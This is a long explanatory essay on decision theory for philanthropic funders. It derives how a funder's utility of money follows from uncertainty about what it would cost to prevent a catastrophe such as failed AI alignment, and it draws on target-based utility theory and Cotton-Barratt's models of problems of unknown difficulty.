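# The shape of a funder's utility of money when the outcome is success or catastrophe

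## The funder's problem and the candidate shapes

For a philanthropic funder, the utility of a sum of money is the value of what the sum can achieve. It usually rises with the sum, but more slowly as the sum grows, because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. When a funder is trying to prevent a catastrophe, the outcome they care about has only two values, because the catastrophe either happens or does not, and the shape of their utility of money is not obvious. Anyone who invests an endowment for this purpose, or decides whether to spend it this year, assumes some shape, even if only tacitly.

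Michael Dickens (2022) encountered the problem in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, while considering whether donors to AI safety should hold shares that do well when AI advances quickly. His earlier model made utility linear in the thing the donor is fighting, which makes sense for carbon dioxide emissions. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, seemed different to him because either it goes well or everyone dies. "It's binary, not linear," he wrote. He sketched a payoff in which researchers must finish some unknown amount of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) before transformative AI arrives. Utility is 1 if they finish enough in time and 0 otherwise.

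With such a payoff, the next dollar is worth the whole future if it completes the research, and nothing if the research would suffice without it or will fall short whatever anyone pays. Dickens himself thought the model too sensitive to guesses about how much research the problem requires, but the payoff is a simple place to start.

### Measuring curvature

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. For example, *Explaining the BDM*, a note on how experimenters elicit preferences, sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $20 at 1. The utility of a cheeseburger is then the probability of winning $20 that a person would value as much as the burger. If that probability is 30%, the burger's utility is 0.3. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

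Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. For a person whose utility is the square root of the money, the three prizes have utilities of 10, 14.1 and 17.3, and the expected utility is about 13.0. A certain payment of about $170 has the same utility, and economists call this amount the lottery's certainty equivalent. This person would trade the lottery for any larger sure sum, even though the lottery pays $180 on average.

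The gap between $170 and $180 arises because the square root function is curved. Marginal value is the utility that one more dollar adds, which is the slope U'(w) of the utility function at wealth w. Here the first $100 adds 10 units of utility and the second $100 adds only 4.1. A function whose slope falls like this is concave, and one whose slope rises is convex. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk* prove that a person who maximises expected utility avoids risk exactly when the function is concave, seeks risk when it is convex, and is neutral when it is a straight line.

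Relative risk aversion measures how strong the bend is. The lecture notes *Risk* credit its formula, R = −wU''(w)/U'(w), to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. R is roughly the percentage by which marginal value falls when wealth rises by 1%. The square root has an R of 0.5. R can change along a curve, but it stays the same in the constant relative risk aversion family of functions, where U(w) = w^(1−R)/(1−R), or the logarithm of w when R is 1. In this family marginal value is proportional to w^(−R), so doubling wealth halves the value of the next dollar if R is 1 and quarters it if R is 2.

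Suppose a foundation with $100 million can toss a fair coin that will either double its endowment or halve it. The certainty equivalent of the toss is $125 million under linear utility, $100 million under logarithmic utility and $80 million when R is 2. The foundation would therefore accept the toss in the first case, be indifferent in the second and refuse in the third. These choices would be the same if every dollar amount were a hundred times larger. For the same reason, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows, an investor with constant R puts the same share of wealth into a risky asset whether rich or poor.

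### Why only the probability counts

How much better a good future is than a catastrophe is a separate question from how much another million dollars would help. Caring enormously about survival therefore doesn't imply that a funder should be very cautious with the endowment, or very bold with it, though people often infer one or the other.

Write u(good) for the utility of the future in which the world avoids catastrophe, u(bad) for the utility of the other, and p for the probability of the good one. Expected utility is then

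(1 − p) × u(bad) + p × u(good) = u(bad) + p × [u(good) − u(bad)].

The funder can't change u(bad) or the bracket, and the bracket is positive, so the option with the highest p has the highest expected utility. One funder might set the two utilities at 0 and 1, and another at minus a million and plus a trillion, but both would choose a grant that raises p to 82% over one that raises it to 81%. Because money affects expected utility only through p, the probability of success when spending reaches w, p(w), is itself the funder's utility of money, up to the choice of zero and unit. The argument requires that there be only two outcomes, so it fails if money left over after a good outcome has a value of its own.

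Experimental economists have used the same algebra for decades to control how their subjects treat risk. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) describes experiments in which people earn "francs" that buy a chance of winning a single $1 prize. If that chance is (francs/2)², one franc for certain gives a 25% chance of the prize, while a coin toss between zero and two francs gives 50%. Even someone who is risk-averse about dollars should take the toss. The experimenter has made that person risk-seeking in francs just by choosing the curve that turns francs into probability. In the funder's problem, dollars correspond to the francs and survival to the prize.

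The result doesn't require all of expected utility theory. According to *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019), it is enough that a person prefers a higher chance of the better prize to a lower one, and treats a lottery over chances as the single overall chance it amounts to. The second assumption matters for a funder who invests before spending. If market returns are equally likely to let the funder buy a 20% or a 60% probability of success, the overall probability is 40%, and that average is the figure to maximise.

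People in laboratories do not reliably reason this way. Oechssler and Sofianos gave 119 subjects in Heidelberg a choice among gambles that paid in tokens, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. Anyone who wanted the €5 should have picked the gambles with the most tokens on average. Only 34% of subjects did so in one task and 17% in the other, much the same as in other studies at that laboratory that paid in money. The evidence is mixed, however. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) had earlier found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality, and the experiments that Berg and colleagues review support the theory more strongly still. None of these results changes the algebra, which describes what a consistent funder would do. They do suggest that trustees may apply the caution they learned with their own savings to decisions where it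 has no basis.

Risk aversion may also have a source other than the curvature of the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a very valuable upside. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, calls the second drinker's attitude risk aversion "in a pure sense" and notes that it appears irrational under many assumptions. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends it, and her theory of risk-weighted expected utility represents it separately from the utility function.

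Buchak's procedure ranks the outcomes of an option from worst to best. It starts from the utility of the worst and adds each further gain in utility, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that much and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. With two outcomes the sum has only two terms:

u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)].

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post on the theory, gives the conditions on r: it is continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Strict increase is all the proof needs, because r(p) is then larger exactly when p is larger, and the agent ranks every option just as an expected-utility maximiser would. Take r(p) = p², the cautious function that Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, uses in an example. It shrinks probabilities of 50% and 60% to weights of 0.25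 and 0.36, and leaves them in the same order. (The Stanford entry lets r be flat in places. A flat stretch would produce ties, though never a reversal.)

Putting the caution back through r is easy to get wrong, because r applies to the probability of the final outcome, not to the probability on each branch of a gamble. Take a funder whose r squares the probability, choosing between a certain 41% probability of success and a coin toss between 20% and 60%. The toss gives a 40% probability of success overall, so its weight is 0.16, against 0.168 for the certain option. This funder should therefore prefer the certain option, as everyone else should. Squaring the probability on each branch and averaging the results would give the toss 0.20 and wrongly make it look better. Whatever the funder's temperament, the only curvature that matters is in how p depends on money.

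### Five candidate curves

The table gives one example of each shape this dependence might take, where w is total spending on the problem in billions of dollars. The formulas are made up and were chosen for easy comparison. The last three columns show how many percentage points a given billion dollars adds to the probability of success.

| Shape | Example of p(w) | Second billion | Third billion | Tenth billion |
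|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w/100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1 × ln w | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Bounded concave | w/(w + 4) | 13.3 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| S-shaped | w²/(w² + 25) | 9.9 | 12.7 | 3.6 |
| Step | 0 below $10 billion, 1 from there on | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The linear curve is a straight line up from zero, so a second billion is worth exactly as much as the first. Effective Altruism Concepts argues that altruists should be close to this case, because the returns to altruistic effort diminish much more slowly than the personal benefit of money. But a probability cannot rise in a straight line forever, and the line in the table reaches certainty at $100 billion. The linear curve is best understood as describing a short stretch of some longer curve, and a small donor may never give enough to leave that stretch.

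The logarithmic curve rises steeply at first and keeps flattening without ever becoming level. Each doubling is worth the same, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion is worth as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. Dickens reports that people in the effective altruism community tend to assume this shape, and objects that a logarithm has no upper limit while a probability does. This objection matters little in practice in the table's example, where the formula passes 100% only at about $22 trillion. A bigger problem is that the formula gives a negative probability below $1 billion. A logarithm can therefore approximate a success curve only over a middle range.

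Dickens preferred a bounded concave curve, which also flattens throughout but approaches a ceiling. Constant relative risk aversion produces such a curve whenever R is above 1. In the table's example, R instead starts near 0, passes 1 at $4 billion and approaches 2. On that curve, funders' utility is almost linear when a field has little money and sharply concave when it has a lot, even if their values stay the same. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives the usual reason to expect concavity, which is that agents take their best opportunities first and are left with worse ones.

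An S-shaped curve starts low, steepens, and then levels off. The first billion in the example adds 3.8 percentage points and the second adds 9.9, as might happen if early grants mostly train the researchers whom later grants employ. R is negative on the lower part of the curve and positive on the upper part. *Risk* recounts that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used an S-shaped utility of wealth in 1948 to explain why one person may avoid risk in some choices and prefer it in others. Likewise, a funder with $2 billion has a 13.8% chance of success and would raise it to 19.5% by tossing a coin for double or nothing, but with $5 billion the same toss would cut the chance from 50% to 40%.

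The step is the binary payoff with a known threshold T: success is impossible below T and certain from T upwards. A second billion takes the chance of success from zero to 100% if T lies between $1 billion and $2 billion. It is worth nothing if T is lower, because the first billion was enough, or if T is $10 billion and nobody else pays. R does not help describe this curve, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. A funder with $5 billion who knows that success costs $10 billion should toss the coin, because a 50% chance is better than none, but real funders do not know T.

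Five decisions depend on which curve a funder faces. A funder on a concave stretch should take less risk in investing its endowment than one on a straight or convex stretch. How much to spend on prevention, and how much to keep for a future that goes well, depends on how quickly the success curve flattens. Diminishing returns favour spreading a budget across projects, while increasing returns favour concentrating it. Whether to spend now or later depends on whether a dollar raises the chance of success more today than the larger sum it could grow into would later. Finally, a funder should hold more of the assets that rise with the danger only if a dollar does more to prevent catastrophe in the more dangerous worlds than in the safer ones.

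## How an unknown cost turns a step into a curve

The step curve assumes that the funder knows the threshold T. If T is $10 billion and nobody else will contribute, spending $7 billion achieves nothing, and all that matters about an investment is its probability of ending at $10 billion or more.

Decision analysts call this step an aspiration-level utility function. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, connect it with Herbert Simon's 1955 suggestion that people simplify decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A manager who has to meet a fixed performance target in effect has such a utility function. A funder who doesn't know the cost faces many possible steps and has to weigh them all.

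Let the threshold T be $5 billion with probability 30%, $10 billion with probability 40% and $20 billion with probability 30%. Now $7 billion gives a 30% chance of success, because it is enough in the cheapest case. With $10 billion the chance is 70%, and with $20 billion success is certain. The single step has become a staircase of three lower ones. More possible costs make for more and lower steps, and when T can lie anywhere in a range, the staircase becomes a smooth curve:

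U(w) = P(T ≤ w).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of T. The funder's utility at a given budget is therefore the probability the funder assigns to the cost being no more than that budget.

The formula still works when the budget is itself uncertain, and LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, gives a short proof. Write X for the sum the funder will have after investing. If X and T are independent, the chance that X equals some particular x and also covers the cost is P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x). Adding up over every possible x gives

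P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x),

and the last sum is the expected utility of X. On the staircase above, an investment that is equally likely to end at $5 billion or $20 billion gives a 65% chance of success. Holding $10 billion in cash gives 70%, although the investment pays $12.5 billion on average.

### Where the curve bends

The slope of U at w is the probability density of T at w, written f(w). It measures how likely the next dollar is to complete the work. U is therefore concave wherever the density falls as w grows, and convex wherever it rises. If the cost is more likely to lie between $3 billion and $4 billion than between $2 billion and $3 billion, the fourth billion adds more to the chance of success than the third.

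Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, describe the two most useful cases. If the probability density of the cost falls from the start, the utility curve is concave throughout. If the density has one peak, the curve is S-shaped, convex below the peak and concave above it. A U-shaped density gives a reverse S, concave at first and convex later, which would suit a problem that is probably either very cheap or very expensive to solve.

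For a funder, a concave curve implies optimism about the cost. In *Expected Utility without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) describe a gambler who judges each gamble by its chance of matching or beating a random benchmark. They call the benchmark pessimistic when its density falls, because then "the worst outcomes are the most likely to happen." The funder's benchmark is the unknown cost, so a low one is good news. A funder whose curve is concave at every budget thinks low costs are the most likely, while a funder on a convex stretch thinks the most likely cost is still above the budget.

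The density also gives the strength of the bend. LiCalzi and Sorato (2006), in *The Pearson system of utility functions*, point out that −U''/U' is minus the slope of the logarithm of the density. Multiplying by w turns this into relative risk aversion:

R(w) = −w f'(w)/f(w) = −d ln f(w)/d ln w.

The overall height of the density cancels out of R. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem needs no spending and a 10% chance that no sum would solve it. The curve then runs from 20% to 90% instead of from 0% to 100%, and every dollar does 70% as much good as it otherwise would, but R at each budget is unchanged.

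### From the ruin of insurers to uncertain targets

The idea began in the study of firms trying to stay in business. In *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game*, the insurance economist Karl Borch considered a firm that must close if its capital falls below zero, and derived its utility function from its best policy for paying dividends. In 1968 he showed that choosing the prospect with the highest probability of survival is equivalent to maximising expected utility, as Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015) recount in *A Target-Oriented Approach*.

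Berhold (1973), in *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions*, used the resemblance for calculation. A utility function that rises between a lower and an upper bound can also serve as a distribution function, so he could use known results about normal and exponential distributions to find certainty equivalents. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) offered three interpretations of the resemblance, though they admitted that none fully convinced them. In one, a person wants to clear a fixed threshold, knows it only imperfectly, and averages over the values it might have, which is almost exactly the funder's problem.

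Bordley and LiCalzi then proved the result from the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a standard foundation for expected utility when people must supply their own probabilities. They showed that, for a finite set of outcomes, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks options by their probability of meeting a random target T, which is independent of every option. The preferences determine exactly one probability measure over states of the world and exactly one distribution function U for T. Most of the proof is Savage's. He had shown that such a person has a bounded utility function, unique apart from its zero and unit. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this function has every property of a distribution function, so some random variable must have that distribution. Nobody could therefore tell from a person's choices whether they were maximising expected utility or their chance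 of meeting a target.

The target in this theorem may be fictional. A shopper's utility function for houses can be rescaled in the same way, even if no real event corresponds to a house meeting the target. Abbas and Matheson prefer to keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results, and they treat a rescaled utility function as a record of preferences only. Their caution matters less for the funder, because T is a fact about the world, even if nobody knows it, and the argument goes in the easier direction, from a belief about T to a utility function.

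Evidence can then change a funder's attitude to financial risk. Two trustees with the same values and temperament may disagree about how boldly to invest only because they disagree about what success will cost. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that the members of a board of executives in this position compare their reasons and pool their probabilities, for instance by averaging them. Averaging can have odd results. If one trustee is sure that success costs $1 billion and the other is sure that it costs $100 billion, the averaged curve gives a 50% probability of success from $1 billion up to $100 billion, where it jumps to 100%. A board with $50 billion that used this curve would swap all of it for an even chance of $100 billion or $1 billion, because the swap raises its probability of success from 50% to 75%.

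### What the equivalence requires

Utility must be bounded, as a probability is, but linear and logarithmic functions are unbounded. Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat such functions as shorthand for a distribution that makes sense only between a smallest and a largest sum. In the constant relative risk aversion family, the density is proportional to w^(−R), and the area under it must be finite if it is to represent probabilities. This requires a maximum cost when R is below 1, a minimum cost when R is above 1, and both when R is exactly 1. If utility has no upper limit, some gambles have infinite expected utility, and the funder cannot rank every option.

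T must also be independent of the funder's wealth. Suppose a dangerous technology is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and prevention costs $16 billion if it advances quickly and $4 billion if it advances slowly. A funder's portfolio is equally likely to end at $5 billion or $20 billion. If the portfolio's value is independent of the technology, the probability of success is 75%, because the funder fails only when it has $5 billion and needs $16 billion. If the funder owns shares that rise when the technology advances quickly, it has $20 billion when it needs $16 billion and $5 billion when it needs $4 billion, so success is certain. If the shares instead fall when the technology advances quickly, the funder has only $5 billion when it needs $16 billion, and the probability of success is 50%. Averaging U(w) over the portfolio's final values gives 75% in all three cases, which is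 correct only when the portfolio is independent of the technology.

For problems like this, Bordley and LiCalzi recommend a separate target for each state of the world. The funder estimates the chance of success in the fast world and in the slow world, using the cost and portfolio in each, then averages the two chances, weighted by the probability of each world. Sometimes a change of units is enough. In their example, a nominal investment return and a nominal target both depend on inflation, but become independent once both are in real terms. Likewise, if research salaries drive up both the cost of prevention and the value of the endowment, a funder could measure both in years of researchers' time. This works only if nothing else connects the two.

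Finally, the outcome must depend on a single quantity. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* confirms the equivalence for one attribute, such as money, but finds that a utility function of several attributes cannot always be written as a distribution function. If success depends on the years remaining as well as on total spending, the curve for money changes with the assumed deadline.

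### Five beliefs about the cost

The table gives the curve and its R for five distributions of T. The formulas hold between the limits of each distribution. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Belief about T | U(w) | Shape | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to b | w/b | Linear | 0 |
| Exponential with mean m | 1 − e^(−w/m) | Concave | w/m |
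| Log-uniform from a to b | ln(w/a)/ln(b/a) | Logarithmic | 1 |
| Pareto with minimum k and tail α | 1 − (k/w)^α | Bounded concave | 1 + α |
| Lognormal with median m and log standard deviation σ | Φ(ln(w/m)/σ) | S-shaped | 1 + ln(w/m)/σ² |

Under the uniform distribution, every billion up to the maximum is equally likely to contain the threshold, so every billion is worth the same. Under the exponential distribution, low costs are more likely than high ones. As Bordley and colleagues note, this gives constant absolute risk aversion, so a funder would take the same gambles in dollars whether rich or poor. As a share of its wealth, though, the funder will risk less as it gets richer, and R rises from 0.1 when its wealth is a tenth of the mean cost to 10 when its wealth is ten times the mean.

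Log-uniform means that equal ratios are equally likely, so the cost is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. Castagnoli and Li Calzi prove that this is the only curve for which multiplying every possible cost by the same factor lowers the chance of success by the same amount, whatever gamble the funder holds. If T is log-uniform from $100 million to $1 trillion, learning that everything costs twice as much lowers the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, whether the funder has $1 billion or $100 billion.

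If the cost follows a Pareto distribution, each doubling of the budget divides the chance of failure by 2^α. With a minimum cost of $1 billion and an α of 1, the chance of failure is 10% at $10 billion and 1% at $100 billion, and R is 2 at every budget above the minimum.

We can also work backwards from R to the belief because, as LiCalzi and Sorato explain, the curvature determines the whole utility function apart from its zero and unit. A funder who adopts an R of 3 at every budget above some minimum is assuming that doubling the money always removes three quarters of the remaining chance of failure. The bounded curves used earlier to illustrate the candidate shapes also imply beliefs about the cost. The implied median cost is $4 billion for the concave curve, w/(w + 4), and $5 billion for the S-shaped one, w²/(w² + 25).

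The lognormal distribution describes a cost whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and its R takes a few lines to derive. The density is

f(w) = 1/(wσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln w − ln m)²/(2σ²)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln f(w) = constant − ln w − (ln w − ln m)²/(2σ²).

The slope of this expression with respect to ln w is −1 − ln(w/m)/σ². R is minus the slope, so

R(w) = 1 + ln(w/m)/σ².

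At the median, ln(w/m) is zero, so R is exactly 1 however wide the distribution is. Below the median, R is less than 1. It reaches 0 at w = m × e^(−σ²), where the density peaks and the S changes from convex to concave.

### The running example

In this example, the threshold T is lognormal with a median of $10 billion and a log standard deviation of 1.5. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real problem's cost. Someone with this distribution thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the threshold lies between $2.2 billion and $45 billion. The budgets in the table are total spending on the problem, including other donors' money.

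| Total spending | Chance of success | Points added by another $10 million | R | Local shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 0.1% | 0.025 | −1.0 | Convex |
| $1 billion | 6% | 0.082 | 0.0 | Linear |
| $10 billion | 50% | 0.027 | 1.0 | Logarithmic |
| $100 billion | 94% | 0.0008 | 2.0 | Strongly concave |

All four rows follow from the same belief about how hard the problem is. Because σ² is 2.25, each tenfold increase in spending adds about 1 to R. The next $10 million does the most good when spending is near $1 billion, where it is worth about three times as much as at $0.1 billion or $10 billion, and about a hundred times as much as at $100 billion.

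Whether a fair coin toss that either doubles or halves total spending improves the chance of success depends on the amount being spent. At $0.1 billion the toss more than doubles the chance, from 0.11% to 0.24%, and at $1 billion it raises it from 6.2% to 8.2%. At $10 billion it makes no difference, and at $100 billion it lowers the chance from 93.8% to 91.8%. Someone who saw only the choices of funders at these four levels might conclude that they had very different attitudes to risk.

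Planning around a single best guess ignores the spread of possible costs. If a funder with $8 billion treats the median of $10 billion as the actual cost, the money looks worthless, and an even chance of $12 billion or $1 billion looks much better than keeping it. On the lognormal curve, $8 billion gives a 44% chance of success and the gamble only 31%. Abbas and Matheson describe the same mistake in companies, where a manager with a fixed target often makes choices that do not maximise the owner's expected utility. They show how to calculate a target that leads the manager to the right choice, but it depends on the gamble as well as the utility function, so the owner has to update it when the gambles change.

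The width of the distribution matters as much as its median. If σ were 0.5, so that the funder knew the cost fairly well, R would be about −8 at $1 billion and 10 at $100 billion, and the curve would look much like the original step. If σ were 3, R would be 0.7 at $1 billion and 1.3 at $100 billion, which is close to logarithmic throughout. Bordley and LiCalzi find a similar flattening with a normally distributed target whose average drifts over time. Risk aversion above the average and risk-seeking below it both weaken as the decision-maker looks further ahead. But as a normal distribution widens, R approaches 0 at any given budget, whereas under the lognormal it approaches 1. A very uncertain funder could therefore have either linear or logarithmic utility, depending on whether the uncertainty is about the number of dollars or the order of magnitude.

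## What is known about the difficulty of a problem

Nothing so far justifies the lognormal cost in the running example, or any other distribution of T. The choice of distribution determines how much financial risk a funder should take, so it needs better support than mathematical convenience. But nobody has solved these problems before, so there is no record of what solving them costs.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that each problem has a difficulty D, equivalent to the threshold T, so that spending D solves the problem completely and spending less achieves nothing. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner can estimate the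 cost because the work consists of doing a known thing many times. The difficulty of a research question is harder to predict, because one part can contain nearly all of it. Even good progress on most of the other parts may give little indication of the total difficulty.

### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

Someone who knows nothing about a problem's difficulty should hold a belief about its cost that has the same form in dollars as in millions of dollars. This leads to a power law. If people then spend z without solving the problem, the cost must be above z, and the belief becomes a Pareto distribution starting at z, with some tail exponent α. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is then α/z. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed this model for the difficulty of building general-purpose artificial intelligence.

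Cotton-Barratt doubted that the Pareto distribution describes what most people believe. It implies that the problem is certainly solvable and that there is a real chance of solving it in the next minute, even when we can see that no solution is close. He also did not know how to choose α, except perhaps by studying a broad class of problems that people have already solved. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked whether any such class follows a Pareto distribution, he answered that he had not really been defending the distribution.

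He therefore made the weaker assumption that we do not know the order of magnitude of D. He stated this precisely as a rule that, for any sum X, the chance that D lies between X and 10X is at most 30%. The running example breaks this rule because it gives a 56% chance that the cost lies between $3.2 billion and $32 billion. Satisfying the rule would require a log standard deviation of about 3 instead of 1.5, and the range with a two-thirds chance of containing the cost would then run from $0.5 billion to $200 billion.

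Plotted against cost on a logarithmic scale, a very uncertain belief forms a smooth, wide curve, probably with a single peak unless we have distinct ideas about how somebody might do the work. Cotton-Barratt proposed replacing this curve with a flat box that runs from x, the lowest plausible cost, to y, the highest. The box is the log-uniform distribution, under which every doubling of total spending adds the same amount to the chance of success. Under the 30% rule, the box must cover at least 3.3 orders of magnitude, so a doubling adds at most 9 percentage points.

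The box is only an approximation, since the hump has no corners, but it becomes more accurate as the uncertainty grows. If the cost is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.5, a 1% increase in spending is worth 3.2 times as much when spending equals the median cost as when it is ten times the median. With a log standard deviation of 3, it is worth only 1.3 times as much.

Learning that past spending has failed to solve a problem raises the chance that the next dollar will solve it. Suppose the cost of a solution is log-uniform from $100 million to $1 trillion. Before work begins, there is a 50% chance that $10 billion will be enough, and the next $10 million adds 0.011 percentage points. If people have spent the $10 billion and know that they have not succeeded, costs below $10 billion are ruled out, and the next $10 million has a 0.022% chance of success. R is the same in both cases,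 because the remaining density is scaled up but keeps its shape. This update requires that people would recognise success. A mathematician who proves the Goldbach conjecture knows it, but a funder of prevention might succeed without finding out, and so should use the lower figure.

Some problems cannot be solved however much is spent. When a reader asked how long to practise a Harry Potter spell before expecting it to work, Cotton-Barratt suggested calculating the chance of success as if the problem were solvable, then multiplying by the current probability that it is. Failure also lowers this probability. In the log-uniform example, someone who began at 50% should be down to one third after $10 billion has been spent without success.

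Returns can depart from a logarithmic curve when we know something about a problem's difficulty. Suppose the work consists of a predictable part that costs $10 billion and another part of log-uniform cost. Spending less than $10 billion then achieves nothing, and above that R is w/(w − 10), with w in billions, which is 2 at $20 billion and 1.1 at $110 billion. Or suppose a slow but certain method costs $100 billion, and there is perhaps a cheaper one that nobody has found. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until spending nears $100 billion, where the chance of success jumps to 100%, and a funder with $60 billion might sensibly gamble to reach that sum. Cotton-Barratt named both exceptions. A third arises when we can see that no solution is close, because the density then rises just above current spending and the curve is convex there.

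### What an extra dollar buys

In a sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt turned these probabilities into benefits. Somebody will probably make fusion work eventually if it can work at all, so the main effect of extra money is to bring the solution forward. His formula for the benefit of an extra dollar is

pB / (S × ln(y/z)),

where B is the yearly benefit of having the solution, S is current yearly spending on the problem, z is total spending so far, and p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches y.

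To derive it, he assumed that other people's spending grows at a steady rate f whatever the donor does. The total then grows at the same rate and takes about ln(y/z)/f years to reach y. Under the box model, each of those years has the same chance of success, pf/ln(y/z). If the solution would have come in a year when others spend S', the extra dollar brings it forward by 1/S' of a year, which is worth B/S'. Since S' starts at S and grows at rate f, the sum of B/S' over many years is about B/(Sf), and multiplying this by the yearly chance of success cancels f.

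For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed yearly spending of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it already has. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar brings 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × 4.6), or about $22, of benefit. If the same 50% chance required 10,000 times as much spending, the benefit would fall only to about $11. Because the guess about difficulty enters the calculation through a logarithm, he thought it would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as perpetual motion, and those that are plainly out of reach for now, such as sending people to other stars.

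A catastrophe has a deadline, and a solution that arrives afterwards is useless. Cotton-Barratt mentions a cipher that somebody wants to break to read a single message, and preventing a catastrophe is more like that than like fusion. The chance of success depends on the total w that everyone spends before the deadline, and an extra dollar adds 1/(w × ln(y/x)) to that chance.

### From one problem to a field

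For a single problem, the logarithm describes only the funder's expectations. Anyone who later learned the true cost would see that success was a step function of spending. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt made the stronger claim that in whole fields with many disparate problems, the results themselves tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources, at least over a reasonable range.

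The companion piece, *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, explains why. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $10 million each to solve and ten that cost about $100 million each. The easier group costs $100 million in total and the harder group costs $1 billion, but the two groups are worth about the same. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings a similar benefit.

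The order in which researchers tackle problems matters little. If they knew every cost and benefit, they would start with the problems that had the best ratio of benefit to cost, and returns would again be roughly logarithmic, provided that benefits vary less widely than costs. Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to model researchers who know nothing about costs or benefits and so might work on every problem at once. It had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return at 1,000 units of spending would be a fifth of what it was at 200, and in the spreadsheet it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the expected 2, because the field was running out of problems. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

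If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise linearly over time. Most of Cotton-Barratt's evidence is of this pattern. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported it for first-rate scientific discoveries, and Cotton-Barratt finds that American drug approvals have been roughly linear in time despite exponentially growing resources. He also cites experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage whenever production doubles.

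These fits are loose, and Cotton-Barratt reports no statistical test of the logarithm against other curves. Regulation and scientific instruments also changed over the same decades as spending. He grants that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain the drug figures. Experience curves follow from the law only if learning effort is proportional to production and breakthroughs multiply each other's savings. His estimate for medical research applies the law but does not test it. If funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy by six months a decade, each 3% of extra resources adds about 0.6 months to it.

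Roland Wagner-Döbler, one of Cotton-Barratt's sources, found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows as the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but as the square root in young ones. A square root has an R of 0.5, so a funder in a young field would have reason to take more financial risk than one in a mature field. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

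Even a perfect fit would not determine the shape of the funder's utility curve, because discoveries are only a means to avoiding the catastrophe. Suppose a field's output is exactly proportional to the logarithm of spending, and success requires some unknown amount of output. If every amount within a range is equally likely, the funder's utility of money is logarithmic. If the required amount follows a bell curve, the required spending T is lognormal and the utility curve is S-shaped.

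### Opportunities that follow a power law

Another route starts from the grants on offer. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts opportunities by cost-effectiveness, the good that each does per dollar. ("Isoelastic" is another name for constant relative risk aversion.) Let E be the total amount that funders could spend at a cost-effectiveness of x or better. If the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution with tail α, then for some constant C

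E = C × x^(−α).

Funders who take the best opportunities first will have worked their way down to x when they have spent E. Solving for x gives the value of the next dollar:

U'(E) = x = (E/C)^(−1/α).

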